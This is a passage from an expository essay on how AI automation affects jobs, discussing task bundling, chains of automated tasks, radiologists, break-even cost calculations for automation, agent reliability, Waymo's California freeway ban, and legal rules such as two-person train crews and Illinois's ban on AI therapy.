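| Before the software | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Same service, same clients | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Four hours with each client, same clients | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| Same service, ten times the clients | 1 | 400 | 10 |

Machines do 90 percent of the original tasks in each of the last three rows, and the firm employs one, four or ten people.

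In all three cases, the remaining task has become more valuable. A bookkeeper who took ten hours to finish a $500 set of accounts brought in $50 an hour. If software now does nine of those hours of work and the price holds, her one remaining hour brings in $500. The price probably won't hold for long, since competitors can buy the same software, and the bookkeeper may not get much of the gain in any case. But only her time now limits how many sets of accounts the firm can finish.

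The third row illustrates what Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, call the focus mechanism. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when machines take over some of her tasks, she can give more attention to the rest and do them better. A manager who no longer schedules meetings can spend more time preparing for a difficult negotiation. The firm in the table would choose four hours per client only if clients would pay for the extra attention or would leave without it.

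The paper's title refers to the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In that theory, the qualities of the tasks multiply. If a person does ten tasks at 90 percent of perfect quality, the output is worth 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent of perfect output. If software does nine of the tasks at 99 percent and the person still does the tenth at 90, the output is worth about 82 percent. Raising the person's task from 90 to 99 percent then adds about 8 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 before the software.

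Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure measures will overstate displacement if tasks are complements, because these measures, including Gupta and Kumar's score, add up tasks one by one. This conclusion depends on some task remaining that only a person can do. Gans warns that wages are harder to predict when full automation becomes realistic, because the employer then has a better alternative to the worker. In the bookkeeping example, an hour on the tenth task is worth $500 until software can do that task too, and then it may be worth almost nothing. Rising pay in a heavily automated job is therefore poor evidence that the job is safe.

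The gains and losses also fall on different people within an occupation. Freund and Mann estimated workers' skills from a long-running survey of Americans and simulated how language models would change their wages. In the simulation, people who chose exposed office jobs because they were good at processing information leave and take large pay cuts. Their colleagues who are good with customers or at coordinating others stay and earn more. The people who gain most used to avoid office work because they were bad at the paperwork. The model holds the prices of what occupations produce fixed, so it leaves out the falling prices that would hurt workers in the bookkeeping example. The results still show how an occupation can survive, and its average wage even rise, while many of its workers end up worse off.

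### Chains of automated tasks

Somebody usually has to check what AI produces, and the checking can take more time than the AI saves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when one check covers several tasks. In its example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI finds the data, builds the analysis and drafts the report in an unbroken run, which the paper calls a chain, she checks only the report, just as she would if AI had only drafted it. Adding a task to a chain adds no extra checking, but it makes an error somewhere in the chain more likely.

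A firm may therefore give AI a task that a person would do better, if the tasks before and after it are already automated. Giving that task to a person would split the chain and add another check.

Suppose three consecutive tasks take a person an hour each. Instructing an AI and checking its final output takes an hour and a half per attempt, whether the attempt covers one task or all three. If anything has failed, the person starts again. If the AI succeeds at each task with probability p, it takes 1/p³ attempts on average to get all three right.

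| AI's chance of success at each task | Average time with AI | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 720 minutes | 180 minutes |
| 70 percent | 262 minutes | 180 minutes |
| 80 percent | 176 minutes | 180 minutes |
| 90 percent | 123 minutes | 180 minutes |
| 99 percent | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |

While the AI improves from 50 to 79 percent, the firm has no reason to change anything. At about 80 percent, automating all three tasks together becomes worthwhile. Automating just one would never be worthwhile, because even a perfect AI would need 90 minutes of a person's time to save 60. The work therefore changes suddenly, after a long period of large improvements in the technology.

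If the three tasks were separated by work that only a person could do, each would need its own check and the firm would automate none of them. The job's exposure score would be the same either way. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand AI the background reading, the slides and the examples as one block of preparation and check the result once. A tutor does similar things a few minutes at a time while talking with a student, so delegating them saves much less.

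To test the theory, they combined Eloundou's ratings of which tasks AI could do with Anthropic's data on which ones it does. O*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks, so they had a language model infer one for each occupation. They also used a set of business processes whose steps practitioners had written down in order. In both sets of data, the tasks that AI does come in consecutive runs far more often than they would by chance. AI is also more likely to do a task in workflows where it does the neighbouring tasks than to do a similar task elsewhere. Among workflows with the same number of tasks that AI could do, it does less of the work when those tasks are scattered.

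The comparison of similar tasks is the most convincing evidence because it helps rule out the possibility that neighbouring tasks are alike. The model predicts that jobs change suddenly, but none of this evidence shows that happening. Firms would also reach their thresholds at different times, so the economy as a whole might change more smoothly than any one firm.

Software engineering may have gone through a shift of this kind. According to Noahpinion, engineers went within a few months from mostly writing code to mostly checking and maintaining code written by AI. Some engineers objected in the comments that writing code had never been the important part of the job. Both accounts could be right, because AI can quickly take over many tasks and leave the ones that justified the salary.

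If Demirer and colleagues are right, we can conclude less from a few years of low unemployment than it seems. Low unemployment in 2026 could mean that bundling tasks together protects most jobs, but it could also mean that many firms are just below the point where automating a whole block of work becomes profitable.

### Radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would overtake radiologists. According to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that radiologists would work with AI.

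He had a point about image analysis. In 2017, a model called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. According to Chicago Booth Review, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 cleared imaging products, which spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs, sharpen blurry pictures and help to draft reports. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a higher count of over 700 models, about three quarters of all medical AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared. Roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some way.

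Hospitals can't find enough radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports about 4,333 open posts in March 2026, which took an average of 130 days to fill. Average pay rose 9 percent in a year to $571,000 in 2025. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. The number of radiologists grew by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR), but imaging grew faster. The share of radiologists leaving the profession each year also rose, from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that Yale researchers found about as many radiologists per person as fifteen years ago. A federal projection puts supply at only 90 percent of demand in 2038.

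A job can survive the automation of many of its tasks partly because it bundles them with others. Besides finding abnormalities, radiologists check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, talk to other doctors and sign the report. Some also perform procedures. When researchers followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012, interpreting images took only 36 percent of the radiologists' time.

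That figure probably makes the bundle look stronger than it is for many radiologists. One reader of the Works in Progress article pointed out that the other 64 percent includes meals, as well as teaching and hands-on procedures, which not every radiologist does. Talking to colleagues came to only about 18 percent. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who now runs an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, which can't have left much time for anything else.

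AI's effect on the number of radiologists hospitals need depends heavily on how much of their time radiologists spend reading scans. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. Suppose AI had halved the time it takes to read a scan over that period, and all other work had grown in line with the caseload. If reading had taken 36 percent of radiologists' time in 2018, the extra cases would have used up all the time saved, and hospitals would need slightly more radiologists than before. If reading had taken 80 percent, they would need a quarter fewer.

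AI also still does only part of the reading. Reading a scan involves answering hundreds of smaller questions, and most cleared models answer just one, by looking for one condition in one type of image. About 60 percent of cleared models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of the scans radiologists read.

When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year, but no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, as faster results led doctors to order more.

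The best objection to generalizing from radiology is that the law protects radiologists more than most workers. The LessWrong post *radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* looked at ten randomly chosen AI radiology products and found that patients could not legally use any of them on their own. Only one had its own billing code, which providers could use only in combination with human work. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The post also points out that the number of training places limits the number of radiologists, so falling demand would lower their pay before it lowered their numbers.

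Pay has gone up, so demand for radiologists has not fallen. But legal protection, an ageing population, narrow software and a strong bundle of tasks would all have kept demand high, and the American figures can't separate their effects. Some hospital managers think the law is the main reason. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. Managers who credit the law point to screening mammograms, where the radiologist typically never talks to the woman being screened and the bundle is among the weakest in the profession. If the rules changed, the first job losses would probably come in mammography.

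### When the job survives for someone else

A surviving job can get better or worse, as with the two imagined bookkeeping clerks, one of whom lost the easy half of the work and the other the hard half. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, found the same contrast between two real occupations, accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Both used to spend much of their time on sums, lists and checking for discrepancies, and computers took over this work during the last forty years. Their wages and employment then moved in opposite directions.

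| Occupation | Change in wages | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39 percent | −32 percent |
| Inventory clerks | −13 percent | +175 percent |

Automating arithmetic affected inventory clerks and accounting clerks differently. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, explains that arithmetic was the part of an inventory clerk's job that needed the most education, so the job became more like stacking shelves once computers did the arithmetic. For accounting clerks, arithmetic was the easy part, and the remaining work called for judgement and problem-solving.

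In what Autor and Thompson call the expertise framework, automating the less expert tasks in a job raises wages and lowers employment, and automating the more expert tasks does the opposite. Some of the 175 percent rise probably has more to do with the growth of warehouses and online shopping than with computers taking over arithmetic. Accounting clerks are the more useful case. Their occupation kept its expert tasks and their wages rose, as one would expect from the optimistic account of bundles, but nearly a third of the jobs disappeared.

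Gans shows that a strong bundle can also protect a senior job while eliminating the less expert one that used to supply the automated task. In a law firm, for example, a partner may advise clients while a junior lawyer reviews documents for her. If AI can do the review, somebody who knows the client still has to judge whether it found what matters. The partner has that knowledge, so she adds the AI's work to her own job, and the firm no longer needs the junior. The model would fit the fall in employment that some researchers have found among young workers in exposed occupations.

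The firm may regret this later, since partners start out as juniors. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2026) treats an apprenticeship as a trade in which juniors do menial work in exchange for training. If AI does the menial work, juniors have less to offer. In the model, the trade is sure to survive if a trained worker using AI produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as AI alone. Below that ratio, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI can end it altogether. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, so the more useful finding is that firms have less reason to train anyone as AI alone gets closer to what a trained person can do with its help.

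### Work that is already sold task by task

On freelance platforms, clients often buy a single blog post or a single logo. The task is already separate from the rest of a job, so bundling tasks into a job should offer freelancers little protection. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), who work for OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients ask for on Upwork in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*. Content writing is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, and Upwork posts for it fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025.

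They sorted Upwork's listings into 63 categories. In 43 of them, the share of posts changed as substitution would predict, falling where ChatGPT use was relatively high and rising where it was relatively low. In six categories the share rose despite heavy ChatGPT use, and in 14 it fell despite relatively little use. They don't claim that ChatGPT caused the changes, and both of their employers sell services to the people under study, so other evidence is useful. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), whom they cite, found that freelancers in categories more exposed to generative AI lost both work and earnings.

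Clients are also bundling some tasks back into single jobs. Posts that involve AI list slightly more tasks than others and combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before. Their fixed-price budgets are about 52 percent higher than those of other posts in the same category and month. A client who can get a draft from ChatGPT may still pay someone to run the whole marketing campaign. This helps freelancers who can run a campaign, but not necessarily those who used to write the drafts.

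AI may also make tasks easier to separate in ordinary jobs. Gans finds that AI can change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of them, merely by reducing the loss of context between workers. In his July 2026 talk, Garicano called unbundling the real threat to workers, because if coordination becomes easy enough, AI will take task after task until little of each job is left. The clerk who needed five minutes to find out what the matching software had done was safe in her combined job. If the software starts attaching a clear note to each account and she can catch up in one minute, her employer will separate the tasks, even if the software matches payments no better than before.

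## When automating a task is too costly or too unreliable

An employer who can separate a task from the rest of a job still has to work out whether a machine would do it for less. The machine pays for itself if, for each item of work,

running cost + set-up cost + checking cost + cost of extra errors < labour cost saved

Running cost is what the firm pays each time it uses the machine. Set-up cost is the price of buying or building the machine, connecting it to the firm's other systems and training staff, divided by the number of items the machine will handle. Checking cost is the cost of the time people spend reviewing its output. Extra errors are mistakes that remain after checking and that a person doing the task by hand would not have made. Their expected cost is how often they happen multiplied by what each one costs.

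### The break-even rule in numbers

Suppose a clerk takes six minutes to enter an invoice and costs her employer $40 an hour, or $4.00 per invoice. Software could enter each invoice for 10 cents, but it would cost $200,000 to install, and the firm expects to process 100,000 invoices with it before replacing it. A clerk would still need two minutes to check each invoice, and one in a hundred would still go wrong in a way that she would have prevented, at a cost of $50.

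| Cost per invoice | 100,000 invoices | 20,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Running the software | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Set-up | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Checking | $1.33 | $1.33 |
| Extra errors | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | $3.93 | $11.93 |
| Labour cost saved | $4.00 | $4.00 |

Over 100,000 invoices, the firm saves seven cents each, or $7,000 on a $200,000 project, and few managers would bother with a project that saves so little. Over 20,000 invoices, the software costs about three times as much as the clerk. The software and the clerk cost the same at about 96,600 invoices. A large firm and a small one can therefore rightly make opposite decisions about the same product.

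In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay formalize this rule. A firm gives each task to the person or AI agent with the lowest cost, including an allowance for risk. For AI, the risks include unreliable output, regulatory breaches and damage to the firm's reputation. The authors stress that they model one firm's decision and do not estimate the effect on employment.

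The clerk's pay affects both the labour saved and the cost of automating, because people also do the checking. If she costs the firm $36 an hour instead of $40, the labour saved falls to $3.60 an invoice. Checking falls to $1.20, but the total cost of using the software is still $3.80, so the firm leaves the work with her. The software saves money only if she costs more than about $39 an hour. Wages could fall below that if clerks displaced elsewhere competed for the remaining jobs. If her cost rises to $50 an hour instead, the software saves 73 cents an invoice.

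The rule also assumes that saving time lets the firm cut its wage bill. Suppose the 100,000 invoices arrive over two years. The software saves four minutes on each, since checking takes two of the original six. That is about 3,300 hours a year, the work of two full-time clerks. If three clerks in one office do nothing but enter invoices, the firm can manage with one. If each of 25 branches has one clerk who enters invoices between other duties, each clerk gains about half an hour a day. No branch can do without its clerk, so the firm pays the same wages plus about $130,000 a year for software and mistakes.

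Saving the half hour may still be worthwhile if the clerks use it to chase unpaid bills. But to cut jobs, the firm would first have to move all the invoices to one office, which is a bigger project than buying software.

### Computer vision as a test case

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere applied a rule of this kind to the whole US economy. They studied computer vision, software that interprets images. They picked 420 tasks from O*NET that mainly involve looking at something, such as inspecting products for damage. For each task, they surveyed about nine people who knew the job to find out how accurate a worker has to be.

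They used the required accuracy to estimate how many labelled images a firm would need and what the computing would cost. They took engineering costs from a case study of an earlier project, which cost $1.77 million for six months of development and about $243,000 a year to maintain. They then compared the total over five years with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the same task.

Their simplest example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Bakers spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients, so a camera that spotted spoiled food could save the bakery about $14,000 a year. Maintenance alone would use up a year's savings in three weeks.

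About 36 percent of jobs in US businesses outside farming included at least one task that computer vision could do, but only 8 percent included one that was worth the cost of automating. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 percent of all pay. The tasks worth automating accounted for 0.4 percent of all pay, or 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks.

The result held up fairly well when Svanberg and colleagues changed their assumptions. Varying the costs one at a time raised the share of work worth automating from 23 percent to at most 33 percent. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, about half of the work was not worth automating. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 percent of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Scale made a bigger difference, since 88 percent of the work would be worth automating if a single system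 could do each task for the entire economy.

They also simulated how fast automation would spread as costs fell. If costs halved every year, half of the vision work would be worth automating by 2026. If costs fell by 10 percent a year, less than half would be worth automating even in 2042. Even in the fast case, the yearly loss of vision work would peak at 6 to 8 percent. By comparison, about 11 percent of private-sector jobs disappeared in an average year between 2017 and 2019, while employers created slightly more. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the same team, describes a first wave of automation followed by a slowdown that lasts until costs drop a lot or firms find new ways to sell AI.

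These estimates date from a time when firms expected to adapt a system for each use. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that the machine would match the worker's accuracy, so they left out the cost of checking its work and of any extra errors, which makes automation look cheaper than it is. They also left out cheaper, less accurate systems that do part of a task and leave the rest to a person, an omission with the opposite effect.

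Some of the same researchers later added the option of partial automation. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues let each firm choose how accurate a system to buy. They found that, for individual firms, it was worth automating work that accounted for 10.8 percent of the pay for vision tasks. Full automation accounted for 2.4 percentage points of that share and partial automation for 8.4.

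Partial automation works well because the final gains in accuracy are expensive. For a simple yes-or-no question about an image, a small system could replace about 80 percent of the human work. To replace 91 percent, Li and colleagues needed four times as much data, five times as many training steps and a model twenty times the size.

Oddly, the more flexible model gives a lower figure than 23 percent, which is a reason not to treat either number as precise. But both studies find that the figure rises when more firms share a system. Li and colleagues' figure rose from 10.8 to 96.7 percent when firms in the same industry group shared one, and to 99.6 percent, nearly all of it full automation, when the whole economy did.

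Svanberg and colleagues doubted that shared systems would spread quickly, because sellers have to win over one firm after another and many firms won't hand over the data a system needs to learn their work. Language models have weakened the first objection, because the same model can read invoices, draft letters and write code for any customer who pays.

### Cheap to run, expensive to use

Language models cost very little compared with people. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and AI agents on the same tasks. The people charged $24.79 a task on average, and the agents cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), a small model got 78 percent of tasks right at about three cents a task, and the best models got 82.5 percent right at less than 25 cents a task.

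The price of using a model seems to matter little to firms when they choose which tasks to automate. Anthropic (2025) found that businesses automating tasks with its Claude models used them more for expensive tasks than for cheap ones. Programming and mathematical tasks cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks but were far more common. The firms presumably choose tasks that the model does well and that are worth a lot to them.

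*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of long tasks in office software, found that agents were much cheaper than junior workers and generally faster. But every model scored well below the workers, whose own scores were far from perfect.

The best later estimate of the combined costs comes from *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a study of security operations centres, where analysts sort through alerts about possible cyberattacks. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues calculated how long analysts would take with a language model's help, including the time spent checking its answers and redoing the wrong ones.

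Suppose an analyst takes 10 minutes to handle an alert by hand and 7 minutes with an AI model, including writing the request and checking the answer. When the answer is wrong, she has to start again by hand, and the alert takes 12 minutes in total. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, she averages 7.5 minutes per alert. If it is right 60 percent of the time, she averages 9, and at 40 percent she averages 10, the same as without the model.

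Casoria and colleagues applied this to a large centre with 1,000 alerts a day, about 200 of which need a person. They tried six types of model and drew the uncertain inputs at random 10,000 times for each set-up. Most set-ups lost money. The profitable ones used very accurate pay-per-use models in centres that could install them cheaply. Renting computers to run a model in-house cost more than it saved.

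The installation cost a model could justify depended mostly on how much of the analysts' time it still used. The most accurate models could justify about 10 percent of the centre's normal operating costs. That figure would have been 80 to 90 percent if they had worked without an analyst, and 20 percent if only the extra time lost to wrong answers had been removed. The price of the model made little difference.

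The study covers one kind of office, and some of its inputs, such as the time it takes to handle an alert, come from the researchers' own experience. It also counts every saved minute as saved pay, which favors AI. No one has yet studied language models as Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, across hundreds of tasks and firms of every size.

### Good on average, unsafe alone

A machine that does well on average may still need someone to watch it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They gave each model every task five times. Some tasks involved research with web pages and files, and others airline customer service. They also reworded the instructions and made the agents' tools fail on purpose.

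The newer models were much more accurate, but a combined score for reliability rose only slightly over the two years. Agents often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on the next. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. The evidence covers only two sets of tasks, and the researchers chose how to weight the parts of their score, but the gap between accuracy and reliability is large enough that different weights would probably not remove it.

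A program's mistakes take less work to handle if people can predict them. Two programs might each process 80 of 100 invoices correctly. If the first fails only on the 20 invoices in foreign currencies, the firm can give those to a clerk, who needs 120 minutes to process them. If the second fails at random, the clerk has to check all 100 invoices, at two minutes each, and then redo 20 of them. That takes 320 minutes, nearly three times as long, even though the two programs are equally accurate.

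People could check less of an agent's work if it could flag the answers likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked the models after each task how confident they were. The newer models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely than older models' did. On the research tasks, however, the newer models were not noticeably better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse, so a person still has to check every answer.

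Rare cases are hard to automate partly because there are so many kinds of them. Suppose 200 unusual situations, such as a supplier changing its name halfway through an order, each occur once in 10,000 invoices. Together they affect 2 percent of invoices. A trial on 500 invoices would include about ten affected invoices, so the firm would see few of the 200 situations before it started using the software.

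Proving that serious mistakes are rare also takes many cases. A firm that wants to be 95 percent sure its software makes fewer than one serious mistake in 10,000 invoices would need to see about 30,000 in a row without one. The firm with 20,000 invoices could not establish this from its own records. Rabanser and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. This may be one reason highly automated cockpits still have pilots.

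Even a better model may make mistakes when it lacks context. An invoice for twice the usual amount may be an error, or the owner may have agreed to it over the phone. If nobody recorded the agreement, the software can't distinguish the two cases. Svanberg and colleagues describe a maker of industrial parts that wanted customers to send in photos of broken parts so that a vision system could identify the replacements. A general model would not have learned to recognise one company's parts, so the company would have to supply labelled pictures itself.

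Connecting to old systems mostly adds to the set-up cost. An accounts program may be decades old and hard to link to other software, so someone has to build a connection and repair it when either side changes. Casoria and colleagues found that the cost of such work, together with training and new procedures, varied so much between companies that they did not try to estimate it. AI agents may help a little. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed data fields and changed formats, which can break ordinary software, most of the models performed nearly as well as before.

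### Waymo and the construction closure

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has had problems with rare cases despite a much better safety record than human drivers. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways.

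Several Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted.

The company and the regulator can both be right, because the 82 percent is an average over all kinds of driving, and construction closures make up very little of that driving. A car could handle every closure badly and still have an excellent average. Waymo had also opened freeways to its cars in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so the average probably reflects city streets more than freeways.

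When a human taxi driver ignores a road closure, the police deal with that driver, but Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in one is likely to be a fault in all. In its second halt of the year, the company stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order does not apply. Under the break-even rule, the expected cost of an error has to include business lost this way, which can far exceed the damage the error itself does.

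Shared software also makes fixes quicker. Once engineers update it to recognise a closure, every car can do so, whereas each human driver must learn separately. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. The cars still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Rare cases have narrowed the area in which Waymo can do a driver's work, perhaps only temporarily.

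### How many firms use AI

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), published in December. The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms.

The share of firms that use AI may understate how much work AI does, because big firms adopt it first. Svanberg and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which fewer than 6 percent of firms used AI-related technologies, but those firms employed 18 percent of workers. The share may also overstate how much work AI does, because a firm where one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has automated its whole accounts office.

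Many firms also start AI projects and then abandon them. Casoria and colleagues cite figures from S&P Global, a financial data company, showing that 42 percent of companies abandoned most of their AI projects in 2025, up from 17 percent the year before. Some of this is to be expected when many more companies are experimenting. It also fits the finding that the machine itself is cheap and most of the expense is in making it useful.

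### Which costs are falling

Some of the costs in the rule are temporary because AI gets cheaper and better every year, so some tasks that are not worth automating today may soon be. The argument that these barriers are temporary is weaker for the other costs.

| Cost | Amount in the invoice example | Is it falling? |
|---|---|---|
| Running | $0.10 | Yes, quickly, but there is little left to save |
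| Set-up | $2.00 | Yes, where firms can share a ready-made system; more slowly where old systems need their own connections |
| Checking | $1.33 | Not much, until errors are rare enough for the firm to stop checking |
| Extra errors | $0.50 | The number of errors is falling; the cost of each one is not |

If running the software became free, the cost per invoice would fall from $3.93 to $3.83. Svanberg and colleagues make the general point that the costs that fall fastest matter less over time, because the slower-falling ones soon make up nearly all of the total. Set-up costs matter more. If AI that writes code halved the firm's installation bill, the software would save $1.07 an invoice instead of seven cents.

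Error rates are falling. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT had experienced workers judge whether a manager would accept, without edits, the work of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from O*NET. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, the models will succeed at 88 to 97 percent of such tasks by 2030.

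AI also improved about equally on short and long tasks, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that it is unlikely to overtake people suddenly across a large group of tasks. They think progress will probably be somewhat slower than they project, because computing power may become harder to expand. But their data stop in 2025, and newer models have come out since.

Whether 97 percent is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. In the invoice example, a check costs $1.33 and saves $50 whenever it catches a mistake, so checking every invoice is worthwhile if it catches at least one mistake per 38 or so invoices. If a mistake cost $5,000, as it might in a large payment, catching one per 3,750 would be enough.

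Suppose software gets 30 percent of items wrong at first and its failure rate halves every two and a half years. The rate would fall below one in 38 after almost nine years, and below one in 3,750 after about 25. Real invoice software would start with a much lower failure rate, and faster progress would bring both dates forward. The gap between the two dates would remain, because it depends on the cost of a mistake and not on the starting point. With steady improvement, software could stop needing supervision on tasks where mistakes are cheap many years before it did on dangerous tasks.

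Slow progress can end in a sudden change, as in the chains of automated tasks that Demirer and colleagues studied. While the firm checks every invoice, each one takes two minutes of a person's time, whether the software is wrong once in ten times or once in thirty. When errors become rare enough, the firm stops checking, which saves the two minutes and may eliminate the last clerk's job.

Checking automated work could even become more expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contrasts automation, which gets cheaper as computing power grows, with verification, which depends on scarce experts who need years to learn the work. If demand for those experts raises their pay faster than their tools speed them up, each check will cost more. The delay before anyone notices a mistake also counts as a cost, and it can be very long for some kinds of work.

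Expensive checking does not guarantee jobs for checkers, because a firm can also use the machine without checking its work. The break-even rule counts only the firm's own costs. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that gave business owners illegal advice, and the risk fell on anyone who followed it. If customers bear the losses from an organisation's mistakes, it will stop checking long before the mistakes are rare, unless liability law makes it pay for them.

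## Laws, agreements and public preferences that keep people in the work

Liability, staffing rules, licences and union contracts are four legal means of keeping people in work that a machine could do for less. Staffing rules set how many people must be present, licences allow only people with a certain qualification to do a task, and union contracts limit the machines an employer may install. Customers can also keep people in work by refusing to use the machine or paying extra for a person.

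### Two people on a train

Since June 2024, a federal rule has required American railroads to put at least two people on most trains, much as aviation rules require at least two people in airliner cockpits. One is usually an engineer, who drives, and the other a conductor, who looks after the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. The Federal Railroad Administration first took up crew size after a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, killing 47 people. In August 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*.

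Rail unions wanted the rule, as did more than 98.5 percent of the roughly 13,500 people and organisations who sent comments on it to the FRA. Six railroads and two trade associations sued to stop it.

The two-person crew rule for trains mainly protects conductors, who number around 40,000 nationwide. It created few jobs, because the largest railroads already ran all their main-line trains with two people. Crews had shrunk from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as the technology improved, and the rule blocks the next cut.

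Railroads can still run one-person trains in some cases. Small railroads that had already run them for at least two years may continue after notifying the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), and other small railroads may start if they carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads must submit a risk assessment and get the FRA's permission. The public has 60 days to comment, and the FRA approves a request only if it finds one person "as safe or safer" than two. In April 2026, First Coast Railroad asked to run one-person trains, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

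The rule also lets railroads decide how many trains to run. Suppose a railroad moves 10,000 cars a day in trains of 100 cars, which takes 100 trains and 200 crew members. If it switches to trains of 200 cars, it needs only 50 trains and 100 crew members. Half the jobs are lost, even though every train still has the two crew members the rule requires. Freight trains have been getting longer, and some are now more than three miles long, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*.

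### An act reserved to a licensed person

A licence reserves certain work for qualified people, even if the work needs few of them. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it treat clients or make treatment decisions. Offenders face fines of up to $10,000. The state's chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the law, which covers everyone who practises therapy in Illinois.

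The number of jobs a licensing law protects depends on which tasks it reserves for licensed people. Illinois reserves the therapy conversation itself, so AI can save a therapist only the paperwork, and she still spends the full hour with each client. Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, requires only that a physician do the final reading of a scan. If software drafts the report and the radiologist needs two minutes to confirm it instead of six to write it, one radiologist can legally do the work of three.

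Customers can also get around licensing rules by using a substitute the rules don't cover. Someone in Illinois who talks to a general chatbot about a divorce is probably not buying therapy in the legal sense, even if the chatbot replaces a few appointments. Therapists can therefore lose some clients even though they keep the exclusive right to provide therapy.

### Someone to answer for the result

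Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and finance chief of every company listed in the United States to certify its accounts personally, so a machine cannot sign for them. Anyone who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The act directly covers two jobs per company and sets no minimum number of bookkeepers below them. The two signatories want accounts they can trust, and for now that usually means having people check them. But if software came to make fewer mistakes than the bookkeepers, the signatories' fear of prison would be a reason to switch to it.

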